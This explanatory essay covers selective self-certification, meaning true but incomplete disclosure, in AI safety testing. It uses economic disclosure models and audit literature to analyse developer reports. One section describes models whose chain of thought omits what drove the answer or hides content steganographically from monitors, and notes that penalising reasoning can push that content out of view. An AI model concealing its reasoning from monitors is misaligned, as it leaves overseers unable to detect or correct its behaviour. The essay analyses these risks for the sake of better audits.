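# Selective self-certification and audit designs that resist it

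## What selective self-certification is

Selective self-certification is vouching for oneself with true results while choosing which results other people see. For example, a company might run twenty safety tests on a new AI model, get reassuring results on only six, and publish just those six, with correct scores and an accurate account of how it ran each test. Readers would get a wrong picture of the model, and checking the six tests more carefully would not correct it, because anyone who reran them would get about the same numbers.

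Selective self-certification can happen wherever the party holding the evidence has a stake in the verdict, as a drug maker does in its trials. The audited party is the one whose conduct or product is being judged. In AI, this is usually the developer (the company that trains the model) and sometimes the model itself.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI model as a computer program that processes inputs to do things like predict, classify or generate. Most of today's models learned to do this from data rather than from hand-written rules. An AI system is one or more models plus the parts people need to use them, such as a chat window. An evaluation is a test of a model whose result someone uses as evidence about the model's abilities or behaviour. For example, a tester might send the model a few hundred dangerous requests and count the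 refusals. Developers describe their evaluations in a system card, a report released with the model that also covers its safeguards. An attestation is a statement in the card that presents a result as evidence, such as a 98% refusal rate.

An audit involves more than an evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims so that others can rely on what the organisation has stated. It calls for audits of leading AI companies to be based on deep access to non-public information. Most outside assessors lack that access and work from public documents and products, so they see roughly what the developer chose to release.

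### True but incomplete

Selective disclosure means showing true favourable results and withholding true unfavourable ones. If a developer lies by reporting a pass where the model failed, an outsider can, at least in principle, catch the lie by rerunning the test or asking for the logs. But a developer that keeps quiet about the failed test has made no false statement to catch. Its disclosure lacks completeness, which means including everything relevant.

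In economic models of disclosure, a sender holds evidence and wants to persuade a receiver. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, models a sender who can prove every individual result but cannot prove that there are no others. The sender must tell "nothing but the truth" but need not tell the "whole truth". This sender lacks what the literature calls perfect self-certification, the ability to prove exactly what one has learned.

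Completeness is hard to establish even when the rules favor the receiver. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, points out that a regulator can check that submitted data are real far more easily than that they are complete, and that even under mandatory disclosure the sender decides which observations are fit to include. Auditors with extensive access face the same problem. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for confirming that auditors know about every relevant system, training run and internal process. They place it at the highest levels of assurance, which nobody can yet provide.

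Ordinary readers are much worse off. *Evaluation Cards (2026)*, which proposes a common format for AI test results, says that readers cannot reliably tell what a report omits. Its monitoring tool, which covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and 101,843 results, found systematic gaps in reporting by developers and others. Such a tool can flag an empty field in a known format, but it cannot flag a test that nobody outside the company has heard of.

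### Where an audited party can select

An audited party can choose what to test, which version to test, when to stop, which results to report, how much supporting evidence to show, and who does the checking. This selection can begin before there are any results, although people tend to think first of results that go unreported.

A developer that expects embarrassing results from a test can choose not to run it. A rule requiring developers to publish every result would not prevent this, because there would be no result to publish. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria instead of checking the ones the company picked.

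The version tested matters because a developer has many. It saves snapshots of the model during training, called checkpoints, and may keep a variant with few safeguards alongside the production variant that customers use. If a test asks how to build a weapon, the production variant may refuse to answer, and a refusal can look like ignorance in the scores. Brundage and colleagues therefore list access to both variants, the low-safeguard one to measure what the model can do and the production one to see how it behaves in use. A score from either variant is true of that variant, but a careless reader, or one with a stake in the result, can apply it to the other.

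Stopping is a subtler choice, as an example from Lou shows. A professor wants a pay rise, and the dean thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the professor's research is good. The dean will give a small rise if that probability reaches two in five and a big one if it reaches four in five. The professor runs a test that good research always passes and bad research passes three times in eight. A pass raises the dean's estimate to two in five, which is enough for the small rise. But the professor can now secretly run another test that settles the question. If it shows the research is good, the professor submits both results and gets the big rise. Otherwise, the professor submits only the first pass and still gets the small rise.

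A dean who expects this will read a lone first pass as a sign that the follow-up went badly, so the pass loses its value. This happens even though the professor must disclose results in order without skipping any, because the professor can still choose where the record ends. Lou's professor can avoid the problem by starting with a harder test, one that bad research passes only one time in sixteen. A pass then immediately raises the dean's estimate of the probability that the research is good to four in five. Further testing could not improve the rise, so the dean has no reason to suspect any.

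With large datasets, the sender can also trim the evidence behind a result. Suppose a model handles 700 of 1,000 test cases safely. Its developer deletes 222 of the 300 failures and submits the remaining 778 cases, 90% of which the model handled safely. Every submitted case is real. Gao shows that senders benefit from trimming in this way until the data look like the natural record of a better product. Trimming makes the file smaller, but a receiver can notice this only by knowing how large the file should be. In Gao's model, senders with a good product and little data are among those harmed, because receivers are as suspicious of their complete data as they are of a larger dataset with the unfavorable results removed.

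A developer can also be selective about who checks its work. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI (2026)* deals with evaluators who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. It considers an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings but still requires disclosure of the visit's purpose and dates. This is a weak safeguard, but the public would at least know that findings existed and that the developer had withheld them.

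Reports on AI evaluations have covered these choices poorly. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) graded 20 reports published between October 2023 and February 2025, giving 0 to 2 points for how fully each described the circumstances of its evaluation. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for the access and resources they had, and 0.15 for how they were selected and paid. The grades measure only disclosure, so a report that admitted to having no outside review, and explained why, could earn full marks for review. Most of the reports did not take even the easy step of stating an awkward fact.

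### One pass in twenty tries

The damage from an unreported result depends on how many there are, and a short calculation gives a feel for the size of it. Imagine a noisy test that an unsafe system passes 5% of the time by luck. One try and one pass would be fairly good evidence of safety. Now let the developer try twenty times and publish a pass if it gets one. Each try fails with probability 0.95, so all twenty fail with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The chance that the unsafe system passes at least once is

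$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

With fifty tries it would be 92%.

A pass is much weaker evidence of safety when it has been picked from many tries. Suppose a safe system passes 95% of the time, an unsafe one passes 5% of the time, and the reader starts out thinking the two equally likely. After one pass in a single try, the odds in favour of safety are 0.95 to 0.05, so the reader should be 95% confident that the system is safe. If the pass was picked from twenty tries, the odds are only about 1 to 0.64 and confidence drops to 61%, because a safe system would almost certainly pass at least once and an unsafe one probably would too. The published statement that the system passed is the same in both cases. A reader who could see all twenty results, nineteen of them failures, would have little doubt that the system was unsafe, since an unsafe system passes one try in twenty on average.

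The 64% figure assumes that the tries are independent. Twenty runs of nearly the same model on nearly the same questions will tend to pass or fail together, which lowers the figure towards 5%. A developer who varies the model or the set-up between tries raises it again. A reader who knows neither the number of tries nor how similar they were cannot calculate the figure.

The hidden count is the number of tests run, which the reader doesn't know. In the model in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure (2026)*, the sender privately learns how many extra experiments it can run, and the receiver sees an extra experiment only if the sender discloses the outcome. Several remedies expose the count, including preregistration (recording the planned tests before the results are in) and append-only logs (records from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed). Economists have also found conditions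 under which every informed party discloses because readers are sceptical of silence. They call this unravelling, and it requires readers to know that the silent party has something to disclose.

### Omissions that do no harm

Every report leaves things out, and most omissions are fine. *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* (Rubin, 2020) distinguishes omissions by whether the missing results bear on the claim. In its example, a woman uses one urine sample for a pregnancy test and a drug test. Both come back positive, and she mentions only the pregnancy. Omitting the drug result doesn't weaken her claim to be pregnant, so Rubin calls this unbiased selective reporting. If she had taken 100 pregnancy tests and mentioned only the one positive, the 99 negatives would matter a great deal, and leaving them out would be biased selective reporting.

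Much therefore depends on exactly what a researcher claims. Rubin borrows a joke about researchers who test 20 colours of jelly bean for a link with acne and get a hit for green. Each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, so by the arithmetic above the chance of at least one false hit is again 64%. If the researchers announce that jelly beans of any colour are linked to acne, the 19 other tests are directly relevant, and Rubin says the researchers should lower the threshold for each test from 0.05 to 0.0025. If they claim only that green jelly beans are linked to acne, Rubin holds that they can leave the other tests unreported.

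The narrow claim is defensible for jelly beans but harder to defend for AI, because almost everyone who reads a system card wants to know whether the model is safe to use or release, rather than how it did on one list of questions. A developer can word each attestation so narrowly that no hidden result contradicts it, and leave readers to draw the broad conclusion. Withholding the fourteen tests in the opening example is biased reporting when judged against that conclusion, however the other six are worded. Rubin's remedy is for researchers to open their data and materials so that anyone can see what they tested. AI developers can do this only partly, since they already withhold some details about chemical and biological misuse to avoid helping people who would attempt it.

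### When the model leaves something out

The public audits developers, and developers in turn audit their models, partly using evidence the models write themselves. Many current models produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. Developers read it for signs of trouble, usually with the help of other software. The text can be accurate in what it includes but leave out what drove the answer.

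*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways this can happen. In post-hoc rationalisation, the answer is fixed before the reasoning begins, and the text is a plausible justification built backwards from it. In scaffolding, the model needs the extra computation that writing the text provides, but the words do not reflect that computation. In steganography, the text carries its real content in particular word choices or orderings that a normal reader would not notice.

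Steganography comes closest to what people mean by hiding something. Rationalisation and scaffolding need no intent, just as a person can give a wrong account of why they picked one brand of soap over another without lying. The monitor reading the text is misled either way. A developer that relies on chains of thought to judge its model can therefore give the public an incomplete account without knowing it, even if it publishes every finding it has.

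Intent matters when choosing a remedy. A fine can deter a company from burying a bad result because the company knows the result exists. Penalising a model during training for what it writes in its reasoning is riskier. Davies and Bearman warn that this creates pressure to keep the penalised content out of the chain of thought while the behaviour stays the same.

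## The disclosure game between a seller and a buyer

Whether a company gains by hiding a bad result depends on what its readers infer when it reports nothing. Economists study this with a game between a seller and a buyer. The seller knows how good a product is and can prove it. The buyer doesn't know, and pays whatever the product seems to be worth. The seller can show the proof or withhold it but cannot forge it, so omission is the only way to mislead. If the seller is an AI developer, the buyer might be a regulator or anyone else who reads a system card to decide how far to trust a model.

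The best-known result about this game is that, under the right conditions, nearly every seller discloses, even those with poor products, without a law requiring it. Much of the later work is about how easily those conditions fail.

### Why silence unravels

Let quality $x$ lie between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and let the price equal the buyer's best estimate of $x$. If nobody discloses at first, the buyer pays the average, 1/2. A seller whose product is worth 0.8 loses 0.3 by staying silent, so that seller discloses, as does everyone else above 1/2. A buyer who realises that only sellers below 1/2 are still silent will pay them just 1/4. Sellers between 1/4 and 1/2 then prefer to disclose, which lowers the price paid to silent sellers to 1/8. This process, called unravelling, brings that price below 0.0005 after ten rounds.

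The rounds are steps in an argument and need not actually happen. A shorter argument gives the same result. If all sellers below some threshold $t$ stay silent, buyers pay each of them the group's average, $t/2$. But a seller just below $t$ could disclose and get almost $t$, nearly twice as much, so no threshold above zero is stable.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says nothing about the number inside, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same logic, the buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six.

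Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gives a proof that holds for any distribution of quality. A seller can always show all the evidence and receive the product's full value, so no seller accepts less. Buyers who draw correct conclusions pay, on average across all sellers, the average value. If any seller received more than the product's value, another would have to receive less, which the first step rules out. Every seller therefore receives the true value, just as if the buyer had seen all the evidence.

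### What the argument assumes

The proof is short because it relies heavily on its assumptions. One is that buyers can check what sellers tell them. Grossman has in mind claims like the weight of a diamond, which anyone can easily verify after the sale, and contrasts them with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Our model refused 98% of these requests" is roughly as easy to check as the diamond's weight, but "Our model is safe" is much closer to the doctor's claim.

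Grossman has a partial answer for qualities that are hard to verify. If a car's workmanship is difficult to describe but breakdowns are easy to see, the seller can offer a warranty against breakdown, and a buyer should be suspicious of anyone who offers less than full coverage. This works only for failures that the buyer will notice and can trace to the product.

The buyer must also know that the seller has evidence, and must notice if part of it is missing. Milgrom acknowledges that this is a demanding assumption. In the model, buyers can verify both the product information and the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know." An auditor of an AI company cannot get such a verifiable attestation of completeness today. Milgrom suggests relaxing the assumption by making the number of data points random and unverifiable, and leaves the idea for others to pursue.

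Milgrom does analyze a milder kind of selection, in which the seller has $N$ results and the buyer has time to look at only $k$ of them. The seller shows the best $k$, and the buyer assumes that every result left out is no better than the worst one shown. If a seller shows the best three of ten scores, a buyer who knows there were ten is not fooled.

Two more assumptions are that disclosure costs nothing and that every seller wants to look as good as possible. The second can fail when firms compete for customers with different tastes (Hotz and Xiao 2006). Telling customers more about the products can make them more willing to switch, which lowers prices for all firms, so a firm with a high-quality product may prefer not to inform them even when disclosure is free.

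Finally, buyers have to do the reasoning. The next section covers laboratory and market evidence on whether they do. Here we assume the buyer is as sceptical as the theory requires, to see how much disclosure scepticism alone can produce.

### A seller who may have no evidence

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye explains why managers withhold information even when releasing it would do the firm no commercial harm. One reason is that shareholders cannot be sure the manager has any information, so a manager with bad news keeps quiet and hopes to pass for one with no news. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the model further.

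Take the uniform seller again, and let $q$ be the probability that the seller has no evidence. A seller without evidence must be silent and is worth 1/2 on average. A seller with evidence stays silent if quality is below a threshold $t$, and those sellers are worth $t/2$ on average. The price of silence is the average over both groups:

$$s = \frac{q\cdot\tfrac12 + (1-q)\,t\cdot\tfrac{t}{2}}{q + (1-q)\,t}.$$

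A seller whose quality is exactly $t$ must be indifferent between disclosing, which brings $t$, and silence, which brings $s$. Setting $s = t$ and multiplying out gives

$$(1-q)\,t^2 + 2qt - q = 0, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad t^2 = q\,(1-t)^2.$$

Taking square roots, $t = \sqrt{q}\,(1-t)$, and so

$$t = \frac{\sqrt q}{1+\sqrt q}.$$

With $q = 0.25$ the threshold is $0.5/1.5 = 1/3$. To check this, take 100 sellers. Twenty-five have no evidence and are worth 1/2 on average. Of the other 75, a third have quality below 1/3 and stay silent, and these 25 are worth 1/6 on average. The 50 silent sellers are therefore worth 1/3 on average, which is the price they get.

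Sellers with the worst products gain from this, since a product worth 0.05 sells for 0.33. Honest sellers with nothing to disclose lose, because their products are worth 0.5 on average and also sell for 0.33. Buyers break even on average because 0.33 is the right price for the silent group as a whole, but they can't tell its members apart.

The share of all sellers who are silent is exactly $\sqrt q$, so even a little doubt has a large effect. When $q = 0.01$, for example, a tenth of sellers are silent.

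| Chance that a seller has no evidence | Quality below which an informed seller is silent | Share of sellers who are silent | Share of silent sellers who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 4% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 64% | 0.44 | 80% | 20% |

If only one seller in a hundred really has no evidence, a tenth of sellers stay silent, and nine-tenths of those are hiding a bad result. Many more sellers can therefore use the excuse "we never ran that test" than actually skipped the test. The excuse also becomes less suspicious as it becomes more common, so a developer can easily hide a bad result on a test that others in its field often skip.

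The chance $q$ can also result from design. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) models a profit-maximising certifier that sells tests to sellers. The certifier's best design leaves some sellers informed and the rest uninformed, which recreates Dye's problem. A regulator who cared only about transparency would choose a less precise test. More sellers would take it, and disclosure would then unravel.

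### When disclosure is costly

In Verrecchia's 1983 model the buyer knows perfectly well that the seller has evidence, but disclosing it costs the seller an amount $c$. The cost might be an auditor's fee, or the damage from telling competitors something useful. A seller of quality $t$ gets $t - c$ by disclosing and $t/2$ by staying silent along with everyone below. The two are equal when

$$t - c = \frac t2, \quad\text{so}\quad t = 2c.$$

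If disclosure costs 0.1, sellers below 0.2 keep quiet and get 0.1. If it costs 0.5 or more, nobody discloses.

Silence is much less ambiguous here than in Dye's model. A buyer who meets a silent seller knows that quality is between 0 and $2c$, which is a narrow range when the disclosure cost $c$ is low. Fining silence also works well. A fine of $f$ lowers the threshold to $2(c-f)$, so a fine as large as the disclosure cost restores full disclosure. Such a fine is harder to use in Dye's model, because an authority that cannot tell ignorant sellers from those concealing what they know has to fine both or neither.

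Both problems can be present at once. With $q = 0.25$ and $c = 0.1$, the indifference condition becomes

$$t - 0.1 = \frac{0.125 + 0.375\,t^2}{0.25 + 0.75\,t},$$

which gives a threshold of about 0.44. Some 58% of sellers are then silent, against 50% with ignorance alone and 20% with the cost alone.

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, argue that the two problems are really one. They give each seller a private disclosure cost that the buyer cannot see. If the cost is always zero, the classic unravelling result follows. If it is the same known amount for everyone, the model is Verrecchia's. Dye's seller has a cost of either zero or infinity, since having no evidence is like having evidence that is infinitely expensive to show. In every case the seller discloses if quality minus cost is at least the price of silence $P$, and the buyer sets that price by the rule

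$$P = \mathbb{E}\left[x \mid x < P + c\right].$$

Unravelling can still occur when disclosure has a positive cost. Suppose disclosure costs 10% of the product's value instead of a flat 0.1. The seller at any threshold $t$ gets $0.9t$ by disclosing and $0.5t$ by staying silent, so the threshold falls to zero and every seller discloses. Bertomeu and colleagues show that full disclosure is a possible outcome whenever the cost never exceeds the value of what the seller discloses. A flat cost violates this condition for sellers with the least valuable products, who would lose money by disclosing.

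Private costs also explain why companies sometimes volunteer bad news. In the older models, a seller below the threshold never discloses. When costs vary, each seller has its own threshold, so a seller with a low cost may disclose a poor result while one with a better product but a higher cost stays quiet. Bertomeu and colleagues fit their model to 19,060 yearly observations of whether company managers forecast their earnings. They estimate an average disclosure cost of about 1.8 standard deviations of earnings, with a spread of about 4.0. Taken literally, their normal distribution implies that about a third of firms have a negative cost, meaning that disclosing benefits them apart from any effect on the share price. One such benefit could be avoiding a lawsuit over silence.

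Disclosure and concealment can both be stable outcomes of the same game. In one of their examples, with a fixed cost of 3, the price the buyer pays a seller who stays silent could settle at about 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8. They argue for the highest price, which comes with the least disclosure, because the sellers who gain when the buyer interprets silence generously can credibly propose it. By this test, full disclosure is ruled out whenever partial disclosure is also an equilibrium. An outsider therefore can't count on unravelling just because it is possible.

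### Dropping the inconvenient data

So far the seller has had one piece of evidence to show or hide. A developer with thousands of test results has more choice over what to show. Gao considers a case that Milgrom left open, in which the buyer does not know how many data points the seller started with.

In Gao's example, a seller offers a rain-forecasting algorithm that is either good or poor. Each day's record shows the algorithm's prediction and the actual weather. The good algorithm correctly predicts a dry day in 60% of all records, and the poor one in 40%. The good algorithm wrongly predicts rain in 10% of all records, and the poor one in 30%.

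A seller with the poor algorithm can trim the file to pass for the good one, which Gao calls an imitation strategy. A convincing 1,000-day record needs 600 correct dry-day predictions. The poor algorithm makes these on only 40% of days, so the seller has to start with 1,500 days. The seller then removes 350 of the 450 false alarms, 100 correct rain predictions, and 50 days on which the algorithm missed rain. The correct rain predictions have to be removed because a file with too many of them would match no real algorithm and would reveal the trimming.

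Imitating the better product takes 1,500 observations of the worse one for every 1,000 of the better one, a ratio of 3/2. In general, the ratio is how often the better product produces an outcome divided by how often the worse product does, taken for whichever outcome makes it largest. Gao proves that these ratios are all that matters about the data when there are many observations. The buyer can use this by requiring sellers to record outcomes in finer detail, which can raise the ratio but never lowers it, so imitation takes at least as much data as before and often more.

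The buyer still sees the size of the file, and uses it. Suppose the buyer starts out thinking good and poor equally likely, and expects a seller to have a middling share of the largest possible dataset. The seller sends a file with the good algorithm's pattern. Gao's formulas then give these beliefs:

- If the file is less than a third of the maximum size, the buyer is 31% confident that the algorithm is good.
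- At half the maximum, confidence is 57%.
- At 60% of the maximum it is 73%.
- Above two-thirds the buyer is certain, because no seller with a poor algorithm could have had enough data to trim.

The first figure is below the 50% the buyer started with, so a small, complete, favourable record leaves a good algorithm less trusted than before the buyer read it. This is because many sellers with poor algorithms trim their records to small sizes to look like good ones. A seller with a poor algorithm and 90% of the maximum data can trim its record to 60% and leave the buyer 73% confident that the algorithm is good.

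The gains from concealment thus go to sellers with a poor product and plenty of data. When there are more than two levels of quality, Gao finds that some sellers in the middle, with a moderate amount of data, may disclose all of it and be believed. With less data, they can't distinguish themselves from imitators, and with more, they start imitating sellers of better products. Buyers also trust a given file less if they think the seller had more data to choose from. By this logic, a large AI developer, which can run almost any number of tests, should have a harder time persuading anyone with a short list of good results.

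All of this depends on the buyer not knowing how much data the seller has. If the buyer does know, imitation fails and the seller again discloses everything. A buyer who knows that there are 1,500 days of records and receives 1,000 can see that 500 are missing, and will assume that the seller had a reason to remove them. Milgrom's argument then applies to the missing records, even if the buyer knows nothing about what is in them.

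Gao also shows that as the buyer's uncertainty about the amount of data shrinks towards zero, the outcome moves smoothly towards the full-information outcome, in which the seller discloses everything. Even an imperfect count of the data is therefore useful, which is encouraging for trial registries and similar schemes. The count must come from a source other than the published data, because a selective disclosure that successfully imitates a complete one looks the same.

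### Research that nobody sees

Sellers in Gao's model are given their data, but real sellers decide how much to collect, often without outsiders seeing. Henry's 2009 article, *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results: The Cost of Proving Your Honesty*, deals with an interested party that chooses both how much research to do in private and which results to reveal. A small example shows where the cost in the subtitle comes from.

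Suppose neither side knows the product's quality, which is again uniform between 0 and 1. The seller can pay 0.05 to run one test, which the product passes with probability equal to its quality. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises expected quality from 1/2 to 2/3, and a failure lowers it to 1/3.

If the buyer can see whether the seller ran the test, the seller won't run it. Testing leads to a price of 2/3 half the time and 1/3 the other half, which averages 1/2, the same as not testing, and the seller has to pay 0.05 for the test.

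Now the buyer cannot see whether the seller tests. If the buyer believed that no test would take place, they would pay 1/2 when shown no result. The seller could then test in secret, show a pass and hide a failure, for an average price of $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 \approx 0.58$. The gain of about 0.08 exceeds the test's cost of 0.05, so the seller would test. A buyer who anticipates this will treat silence as a failed test and pay only 1/3. Not testing then brings the seller 0.33, while testing brings an average of 0.5 minus the 0.05 cost, or 0.45. The seller therefore tests, without misleading the buyer, and earns less than the 0.50 that an observable promise not to test would have brought.

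Hidden research therefore does not necessarily leave the buyer badly informed. In this example the buyer learns the result every time, and the seller bears the waste. But the buyer has the advantage of knowing that only one test was possible and what it cost. If the buyer doesn't know how many tests were possible, the problem becomes more like Gao's.

Being able to check each result is not enough to repair such a relationship. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, studies a firm that hires a scientist to develop a drug. The scientist may find a promising sign before anyone achieves success, and may want to hide it, because a firm that knew the drug was promising would offer a smaller bonus for success. Under Li's optimal contract, pay does not depend on reports, and the firm offers bonuses for success on a schedule fixed in advance. The same contract remains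 optimal when the firm can verify every finding the scientist reports, because the scientist can still withhold findings.

### The objection to compulsory disclosure

Sellers can be required to publish all their test results so that they don't hide the bad ones. The main objection to this remedy is that a seller who must publish may prefer not to test. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) made this a standard concern in the economics of disclosure.

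In the example above, suppose a law makes the seller publish any test result, and everyone obeys it. A seller who publishes nothing must then have run no test, so the buyer still pays 1/2 for the product. Testing costs 0.05 and also brings 1/2 on average, so the seller stops testing. The buyer, who learned before the law whether the product passed, now learns nothing. The seller is better off, because it can skip the test and the buyer will believe that it did.

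The incentive is stronger when the seller has to meet a minimum standard. If a regulator allows any product with an expected quality of at least 0.4, an untested product, at 0.5, is allowed. If the seller tests it, there is a one-in-two chance that it fails, which would lower its expected quality to 0.33 and get it banned. A seller who must publish the result would refuse this test even if it were free. If the minimum is 0.6 instead, the incentive reverses, because the product is banned without a test and has an even chance of being allowed with one. Whether the rule encourages or discourages testing depends a good deal on how it treats untested products.

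Economists disagree about how much the lost testing matters. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that voluntary disclosure leads to too much information gathering and that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable. This is right in the example because none of the buyer's decisions depend on quality. The 0.05 spent on testing is therefore a pure loss to society, and a law that prevents it is beneficial.

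Information about dangers is different, because people can act on it. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, accept that mandatory disclosure is better for whatever information firms already have. But they find that firms learn more about the risks of their products when they are free to keep quiet about bad findings, so voluntary disclosure could leave society better off. The case for testing is probably even stronger for AI, because a dangerous model can hurt people who never bought it and whose losses are not reflected in its price.

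What the seller suspects before investigating also matters. Bar-Gill and Porat, in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (2020), note that the favourable result for compulsory disclosure holds when seller and buyer start out equally informed. When the seller starts out knowing more, as owners often do, compulsory disclosure no longer gives the ideal outcome and voluntary disclosure is sometimes better. AI developers are in this position, because after months of training a model they have a fair idea of which tests it would do badly on. Schweizer, in *Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure*, adds that the seller's bargaining power matters, and that there can be too little investigation even when disclosure is voluntary.

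### Making testing compulsory too

The natural reply is to require the test as well as the publication. This deals directly with the objection, since a seller who must test cannot choose to stay ignorant. It also sets Dye's $q$ to zero, because everyone knows that the seller has a result. Buyers then infer from silence that the result is bad, so in theory the duty to publish becomes almost unnecessary.

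The difficulty then becomes choosing the test. A rule can only require tests that somebody has thought of, and a developer that runs them can still avoid testing for anything else. If the rule lets the seller design the test, the seller will choose a design that suits its interests. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, in *Test Design* (2019), find that when sellers choose what information a test provides, simple pass/fail tests are likely to take over the market. A planner could get better information and waste less on testing by raising the standard for a pass.

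Compulsory tests also cost money, and some people will respond by doing less. Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025), in *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, model a journal that can either require preregistered experiments or also accept cheaper studies, which researchers can manipulate more easily. If experiments are expensive enough, requiring them is a mistake, because researchers will run them only for a good chance of publication, and the journal has to publish unimportant results to offer that chance. This conclusion holds even though readers in the model take published results at face value, and so have no defence against manipulation.

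This last problem seems less serious for the largest AI developers. Most safety tests are cheap compared with training a leading model, and few companies would abandon a model to avoid running them. The problem matters more for small developers and academics, and for tests that need months of expert time. A combined duty to test and publish therefore looks like a sound answer for known dangers and well-funded companies, but it does little about dangers the rules don't list.

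### Rival informed parties

Everything so far relies on a buyer who is sceptical and knows what to be sceptical about. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts argue that competition can partly replace this scepticism, because even a naive buyer can reach the right decision if several informed parties with opposed interests are trying to persuade them.

Suppose a rival holds the same evidence as the seller. The seller wants the buyer's estimate to be as high as possible, and the rival wants it to be as low as possible. The rival will show the evidence if the estimate is above the true value, and the seller will show it if the estimate is below, so the estimate must end up at the true value. The buyer only has to understand the evidence when someone shows it, and doesn't have to know how many tests there were or be suspicious of anyone.

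This is an advantage over unravelling, but it requires that, for every mistake the buyer might make, someone both wants to correct it and has the proof. Competitors may lack that proof because they usually can't see a company's internal test results. A competitor who knows only what the company has published is no better informed than the buyer.

Partial access can leave buyers better informed even though it makes sellers disclose less. Suppose that whenever Dye's seller, with $q = 0.25$, hides a bad result, a rival finds and reveals it half the time. Buyers then have less reason to suspect a seller who still appears silent, so the price they pay such a seller rises from 0.33 to 0.39. Sellers with values between those two prices, who used to disclose, now stay silent. Even so, the share of all sellers who successfully hide a result falls from 25% to about 15%.

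The parties' interests must also conflict over the information being withheld. Two developers will readily expose each other's individual flaws, but if their models share a weakness that would frighten off both developers' customers, neither wants to bring it up. Rivals can also settle privately or agree to leave each other alone. An outside critic with nothing to sell avoids some of these problems but usually has the least access. Some AI researchers hope to get around this by having two AI models argue opposite sides of a question, since developers can give both models the same evidence and reward each for exposing what the other leaves out.

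## How people respond to silence in experiments and markets

The unravelling argument depends on buyers treating silence as bad news. If they barely react to it, sellers with mediocre products can keep quiet and do well. Economists have tested buyers' scepticism both in laboratories and in markets where some sellers stay silent.

### A guessing game

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied disclosure with a simple game between a sender and a receiver. The sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5 and can either report it or say nothing, but cannot lie. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more the closer their guess is to the number, and senders earn more the higher the guess. In theory, every sender with a 2 or more should report it, and a receiver who hears nothing should guess 1.

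In practice, senders reported high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld numbers. A small error by receivers is enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose senders hide every 1 and 2 and report everything else, so that the hidden numbers average 1.5. If receivers correctly guess 1.5, a sender with a 2 does better by reporting it. But if receivers guess 2.5, senders with a 1 or a 2 do better by staying quiet, so they will keep doing so.

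Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they believed. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld, so hiding low numbers was mostly based on sound judgement of the receivers. The receivers' guesses fitted their own stated beliefs, which suggests that they weren't just guessing carelessly, but they were wrong about what senders were hiding.

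This weak scepticism appeared when receivers did not get repeated feedback. A player who keeps finding out that the hidden number was a 1 or a 2 can learn what silence means, but someone who reads a company's report usually doesn't find out what the company omitted.

The model from the previous section gives a sense of how much a few trusting buyers matter. Quality is again uniform between 0 and 1, and every seller has evidence that costs nothing to show. Let a share $n$ of buyers ignore silence and pay a silent seller the overall average, 1/2. The others correctly infer that silent sellers are below some threshold $t$ and pay $t/2$. A seller at the threshold gets the same from silence as from disclosure, so

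$$\frac n2 + (1-n)\,\frac t2 = t, \quad\text{which gives}\quad t = \frac{n}{1+n}.$$

If half of buyers are naive, the bottom third of sellers stay silent. If a tenth are naive, the bottom 9% do. In Dye's model, the bottom 9% stay silent when just one seller in a hundred has no evidence, so doubt about whether evidence exists increases silence more than naivety does. Buyers in Dye's model break even on average, but naive buyers lose money. When half of buyers are naive, the silent products are worth 0.17 on average and sell for 0.33, and the naive buyers bear the whole loss.

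### Hygiene stickers in the United Kingdom

Restaurants offer a good natural comparison because the same rating scheme operates under two rules. Local authority officers in England, Wales and Northern Ireland inspect food businesses and rate their hygiene from 0 (urgent improvement necessary) to 5 (very good). Businesses have had to display the rating at their premises in Wales since 2013 and in Northern Ireland since 2016, but display is voluntary in England.

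In autumn 2025 the Food Standards Agency, which runs the scheme, sent mystery shoppers to 1,336 businesses to see which ones displayed a sticker.

| | England | Wales | Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker at the premises | 70% | 95% | 92% |
| Sticker at the premises, businesses rated 0 to 2 | 1 of 20 | 16 of 19 | 4 of 6 |
| Rating on the business's own website, if it has one | 9% | 8% | 2% |

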